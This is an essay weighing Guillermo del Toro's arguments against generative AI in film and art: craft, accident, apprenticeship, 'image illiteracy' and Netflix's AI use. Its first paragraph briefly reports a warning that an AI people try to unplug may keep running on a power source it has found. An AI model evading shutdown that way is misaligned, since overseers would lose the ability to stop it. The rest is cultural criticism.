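Del Toro added the Creature's ability to survive fire, bullets and dynamite, and he uses this immortality to make it lonely. A director who wanted to frighten people about AI could have used the same addition to show a creature that nobody can switch off. DiCarlo told WBUR that people who expect to unplug a dangerous AI may find it still running, because it has already worked out another source of power.

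### Questions he leaves alone

Del Toro's attack on AI in Lyon, as Euronews reported it, was about art, and so were his answers on Reddit in September 2026, which appear in Cartoon Brew's *Guillermo Del Toro On What Artists Lose To AI*. He did not talk about AI escaping human control, or about human extinction, at Venice, in Lyon or on *Fresh Air*. He mentioned a "pause" in one sentence of a radio interview, but did not say who should stop, what they should stop doing, or for how long. That sentence is not enough to count him among the campaigners for a halt to AI development.

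*More than 400 artists send letter to Trump over AI companies* (Mouriquand, 2025) reported that del Toro was among the artists and executives who signed an open letter to the White House in March 2025. According to the trade magazine Broadcast, OpenAI and Google had made submissions to the government about copyright and the training of AI, and the signatories asked it to uphold the existing law. Five months later, del Toro told reporters in Venice that AI did not frighten him. This is compatible with signing the letter, since the signatories were objecting to what companies were doing with other people's work.

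## Why does del Toro reject generative AI in art, and what is said against him?

On *Fresh Air*, Terry Gross asked del Toro whether he had used any AI in making *Frankenstein*. He said he was not interested in AI, "particularly generative AI", and never would be. He was 61 and hoped to remain uninterested "until I croak". He had recently replied "I'd rather die" when somebody emailed to ask his stance on AI.

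Taken literally, this describes his attitude but does not establish how the film was made. He had been more direct in Lyon earlier that month, where Euronews reported him calling the film "an opera, made by humans for humans" and finishing with an obscenity aimed at AI. He had already dismissed AI art in an earlier talk at the British Film Institute (BFI), quoted by Inverse, saying AI had shown that it could make "semi-compelling screensavers".

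### A song that somebody else wrote

Del Toro explained his objection to generative AI by telling Gross that singers filter a song through their own lives, even when it has been recorded six or seven times before. He said this is "not remixing", and gave the examples of Johnny Cash singing "Hurt", which Trent Reznor wrote, and Joe Cocker singing the Beatles.

The examples are well chosen because neither singer wrote the song. People often defend generative AI by pointing out that human artists also learn from existing work and recombine it. Del Toro can accept that, and he has to, because he has just filmed a novel that many others had filmed before him. For him, the value lies in what the artist who borrows has lived through. Reznor wrote "Hurt" in his twenties, but Cash recorded it when he was ill and near the end of his life, and the same words of regret sound different coming from him.

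But a person usually operates a generative tool, and that person has life experience too. Somebody who has lost a parent might spend weeks discarding images until one is right, and those choices would express some of their grief. Del Toro's own experience also reaches the screen through other people's work, since he doesn't build the sets himself. Unlike a program, though, his builders bring their own experience to the job. Still, his argument is strongest against the user who types one sentence and keeps the first picture.

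### How the Pale Man lost his face

In answers on Reddit in September 2026, reported by Cartoon Brew, del Toro explained what he would lose by using a fast tool. His example was the Pale Man, the monster in *Pan's Labyrinth* (2006) that sees through eyes in the palms of its hands. He and his team first sculpted it as an old man with a face. Then he saw a photograph of a manta ray and, within the same week or month, the poster for Don Coscarelli's horror film *Phantasm*. The two images led him to say "Let's take out the face", and he then put the eyes on the hands. The eyes also recall stigmata, the wounds of Christ, and come from his Catholic upbringing, according to BFI's *Guillermo del Toro's advice for young filmmakers*.

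Del Toro credited the design to the month or two he had spent "living with the idea of this creature". AI "can get you to the middle really fast", he said, but the top tenth comes from a back-and-forth with the process. The earlier version, an old man, was presumably already a decent monster. A director who can generate a hundred finished-looking old men in a morning has less reason to spend two months on the design, and del Toro needed to be still working on it when he happened to see a manta ray.

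That is a good argument about how people work, but del Toro also meant it as an argument about what machines can produce, and there it is weaker. He called AI an engine for "permutations of things that are already done" and contrasted it with creation, which makes things that have never been done. Yet he built the Pale Man out of a fish, a film poster and a religious image. He anticipated this objection by calling such combinations "alchemy", but that doesn't explain why a program couldn't find them. Nobody could tell from the finished creature whether a person or a program had thought of moving its eyes to its hands.

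The story does show the value of having someone who recognises the right combination. Del Toro said that designing a creature often depends on "what you take out". A patient artist could start with an AI-generated image of an old man, spend two months with it and then remove the face. But few producers would pay for those two months after seeing how quickly the image was generated.

### Accidents and apprentices

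Del Toro said on Reddit that about 30% of a great image happens by accident, as when water hits the lens or the camera shakes. When he asked Christopher Nolan how he filmed Matt Damon adrift in a stormy ocean for *The Odyssey*, Nolan said they had put Damon in a real storm at sea. Del Toro also remembered James Cameron showing him a shot from *Terminator 2* in which Robert Patrick breaks a car window with his arm. Cameron said his team had added the flares in the shot because an audience believes an image with an accident in it.

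The Cameron story weakens his case. If a film-maker can fake an accident convincingly, the audience doesn't need a real one, and software could supply the fake. Del Toro replied that the best accidents are the ones nobody seeks, which "occur from the interaction with reality". He is surely right that a storm can give a director something he would never have thought to ask for. Generative tools also surprise their users, but those surprises don't come from putting an actor in a real sea.

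He also fears the loss of apprenticeship: "You're never a master; you're always an apprentice." He had explained this more fully at San Diego Comic-Con in July, while announcing a 3D re-release of *Pan's Labyrinth* with "absolutely no goddamn AI" in the conversion. "It's not about who gets the job," he said, according to Euronews. "We are protecting a lineage of art." In his view, if one generation fails to learn a craft, later ones lose the history of the medium. As a young man, del Toro himself could find nobody in Mexico who specialised in effects makeup, so he studied under the American makeup artist Dick Smith and then worked in the trade for more than a decade.

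This is his best argument, because it holds even if AI does the work well. As the tools improve, studios need fewer beginners for the dull shots they would have learned from, and eventually fewer people may be able to judge whether the AI's work is good.

A studio could train apprentices in one department and use AI in another, so it doesn't follow that every artist must refuse AI. Del Toro is also relaxed about other changes in film-making. He has shot digitally since *Pacific Rim*, while Nolan, Paul Thomas Anderson and Quentin Tarantino insist on film. He finds it "beautiful" that directors dedicate themselves to different things, and says he is fighting for puppets, makeup and real props. By that standard, he might accept a director using AI if that director cares mainly about the script. He could answer that a digital camera still records what people have put in front of it.

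### Fascism in the headlines

On 4 January 2026, del Toro accepted a directing award at a brunch held by the trade paper Variety. According to Blaze Media's transcription, he said that a time when people tell you art is not important "is always the prelude to fascism". He added that when they tell you an app can do art, you should ask why they "want it so bad" if it is so easy and unimportant. His answer was that they think they can debase everything that makes people "a little more human".

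Del Toro used the phrase "prelude to fascism" about contempt for art, but the headline of PinkNews' *Guillermo del Toro says AI art is a 'prelude to fascism'* (2026) applied it to AI art. Variety's post about the speech, which Dark Horizons (2026) reproduced, had already combined his sentences so that he appeared to say that telling people an app can do art "leads to fascism".

The headline is close to what he thinks, though it misreports the sentence. In Lyon he had complained that people hear both that art is unimportant and that they can make it on an app, and had said that robbing people of art and emotion leads towards "the aesthetics of fascism". TheWrap's *Cannes* (2026) reported that he brought up the app again in May 2026, after a screening of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which is set in Franco's Spain. He seems to believe that anyone who thinks a program can make art already has little regard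 for art.

"Always" is historically wrong, because the Nazis did not tell Germans that art was unimportant. They commissioned films, staged enormous exhibitions and banned painters because they thought art mattered a great deal. Also, not everyone who likes AI tools despises art. Some want to make it but have never been able to draw.

His question about why "they" want art so badly is harder to dismiss. A company that trains a model on artists' work shows that the work is worth having, so it can't plausibly call it worthless when the artists ask for payment. But this is a reason to pay artists or ask their permission. It wouldn't apply to a company that did both, and del Toro would still rather die than use that company's product.

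### Image illiteracy

Del Toro said "We are on the verge of image illiteracy" at a Hollywood dinner on 15 June 2026, where he received the BFI Fellowship. Geo News (2026) quoted him as saying that an image exists "to connect us, to make us feel beauty" and not just to be there. He called the pact between man and image "sacred" and traced the impulse behind it to cave painting. He probably meant that people who see endless pictures nobody made will stop looking for another person behind a picture. That would extend his point about Cash from the singer to the listener. This is a guess about the future, though, and people surrounded by fakes may instead learn to look harder.

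IANS reported that del Toro also called AI itself "natural stupidity" at that dinner. If he did, he reversed his earlier view. In 2023 he told Euronews at the Annecy animation festival, "Every intelligence is artificial. Stupidity is natural", contrasting AI with stupidity, and advised people not to be afraid of any intelligence.

The agency was retelling Variety's report and quoted only the words "natural stupidity". Its wording isn't fully reliable, since it has del Toro calling the "agreement" between man and image sacred where other reports have "pact". "Pact" was probably his word, because he was still using it in the autumn. Lee (2026), in *Guillermo del Toro on Pan's Labyrinth at 20*, used "We have to renew the pact with images" as the headline for an account of his appearance in Los Angeles on 2 October. Ruimy (2026), in *Guillermo del Toro Warns AI Is Leading Us Toward "Cinema Illiteracy"*,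 mentions "natural stupidity" alongside del Toro's criticism of the belief that machines can make art. Del Toro may have been calling that belief stupid, which would fit what he had said for three years.

### Who can afford to refuse?

Roger Avary, who shared an Oscar for writing *Pulp Fiction* and is using AI on his upcoming projects, called del Toro's June remarks the "last ditch of a desperate critic". Ruimy, who runs the film site World of Reel, says Avary turned to AI because he can't finance films costing $100 million or more, whereas Netflix has given del Toro that kind of money and del Toro "believes that's the way it should remain".

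The reported speech doesn't support that last remark. Del Toro has also worked without such backing. He said at Cannes that nobody had wanted to finance *Pan's Labyrinth*, the film that features the Pale Man, and that everything that could go wrong in production did. Handmade work can be cheaper still. Tyler Tavernier, a young artist who attended del Toro's class for the BFI, made his own bioplastic from okra, plantain and coffee beans for a stop-motion puppet film.

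A director can't stage a naval battle with okra, however. Some directors can make their film only with AI, and in those cases the tool doesn't cut short months of sculpting or displace apprentices, so most of del Toro's arguments are weaker. He said at the June dinner that people like him were "gate-holders", not gatekeepers, who let more people into "the church of cinema". Avary could fairly ask why directors shouldn't use AI, then, if it is the cheapest way in.

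Del Toro has at least spent his own money on his principles. He wondered who would ever pay to convert *Pan's Labyrinth* to 3D. "Turns out I paid for it," he said in Los Angeles. *Guillermo del Toro rules out AI for Pan's Labyrinth 3D re-release* notes that the methods he insisted on are more expensive than AI. This shows that he is sincere and that he can afford the more expensive methods.

Ruimy's other complaint is that *Frankenstein* looks so glossy and relies so much on computer-generated imagery that AI might as well have made it. Del Toro said in Lyon that "all the sets are real" and that the film used painstakingly built miniatures, but a film with real sets can still contain many digital shots. *Frankenstein* won its Oscars for physical crafts and wasn't nominated for visual effects, but we can't infer from that how many digital shots it has.

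Even a film full of digital effects would be consistent with his position, because in ordinary computer graphics artists model, light and animate what appears on the screen. Del Toro made this distinction when he said of the *Pan's Labyrinth* conversion, for which people worked on every element by hand, that "a human made a decision of depth."

Ruimy's criticism of the film's gloss is stronger. Del Toro praises accidents and says his film defends the right to be imperfect, so a viewer who finds the images immaculate may wonder why they show no accidents. And if a critic can mistake the work of so many people for a machine's, viewers can't always tell from the film that people made it, so del Toro needs them to know how he made it and to care.

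### The company that pays for his films

*Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reported in July that Netflix had already used generative AI on about 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production. *Netflix says it has used AI in over 300 titles* (Vivek, 2026) explained that the tools produced material including crowds, battles and environments faster and more cheaply. The figure is Netflix's own, and a film with one generated background presumably counts as much as a film with fifty.

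Bryant (2026), in *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher's 'Cliff Booth' Possible*, reported in December that Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, credited AI with making Fincher's new film possible as well as cheaper. Sarandos has an obvious interest in saying so. But Fincher is an established director, and his use of AI doesn't fit the simple view that rich directors refuse it and poor ones need it.

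Sarandos introduced del Toro at the June dinner. Netflix executives were in the room when del Toro attacked artificial images, and he is developing his next stop-motion film, *The Buried Giant*, at the company. He refuses to use generative AI himself but doesn't boycott a studio that does. This is consistent with his promise, which was only to keep it out of his own work. But it limits what his refusal can achieve, because the same subscriptions pay for his sets and for other directors' AI-generated crowds.

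Those crowds show where he and Netflix disagree. Few viewers hope to connect with the fortieth soldier in a battle, and Netflix can argue that a program may as well fill in what nobody looks at. Del Toro considers no part of the picture filler. He told the BFI's students that sets and wardrobe "are not ornamental, they're storytelling devices". *Frankenstein* is good evidence that a director can make a film that way, but plenty of films contain backgrounds that nobody designed with much care. Audiences lose little when AI generates those instead, though a junior artist may miss out on a first job.

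### Would anyone pay for the screensavers?

In his "screensavers" talk, del Toro asked how much people would pay for AI's images, and whether the images would make them cry because they had lost a son or a mother, or had "misspent their youth". He answered no, with an expletive.

On whether people will pay for AI-generated images, events have gone against del Toro. Netflix's subscribers are paying for films and series that contain them, and The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026) shows that many have already watched them. The producer Jason Blum, quoted by Gizmodo, said, "The consumer does not care if what they're looking at is AI". But subscriptions are weak evidence, because a monthly fee doesn't show what anyone would pay for a particular film, including del Toro's. Some viewers do care. Gizmodo recalled complaints about the horror film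 *Late Night With the Devil*, which used AI for a few illustrations, and noted that more films now state in their credits that they used none. Producers probably wouldn't include such a notice if they thought no viewers cared.

Netflix's figures can't show whether generated art can make people cry, because a viewer who cries at one of those 300 titles is mostly responding to what people wrote and performed. A better test would be a wholly generated film that consoled a grieving person, and del Toro would be rash to bet that no such film will ever exist. If one did, he would have to give up his jibe about screensavers, but he could keep what he said about Cash, since people comforted by a condolence letter may still mind learning that nobody was sorry when it was written.
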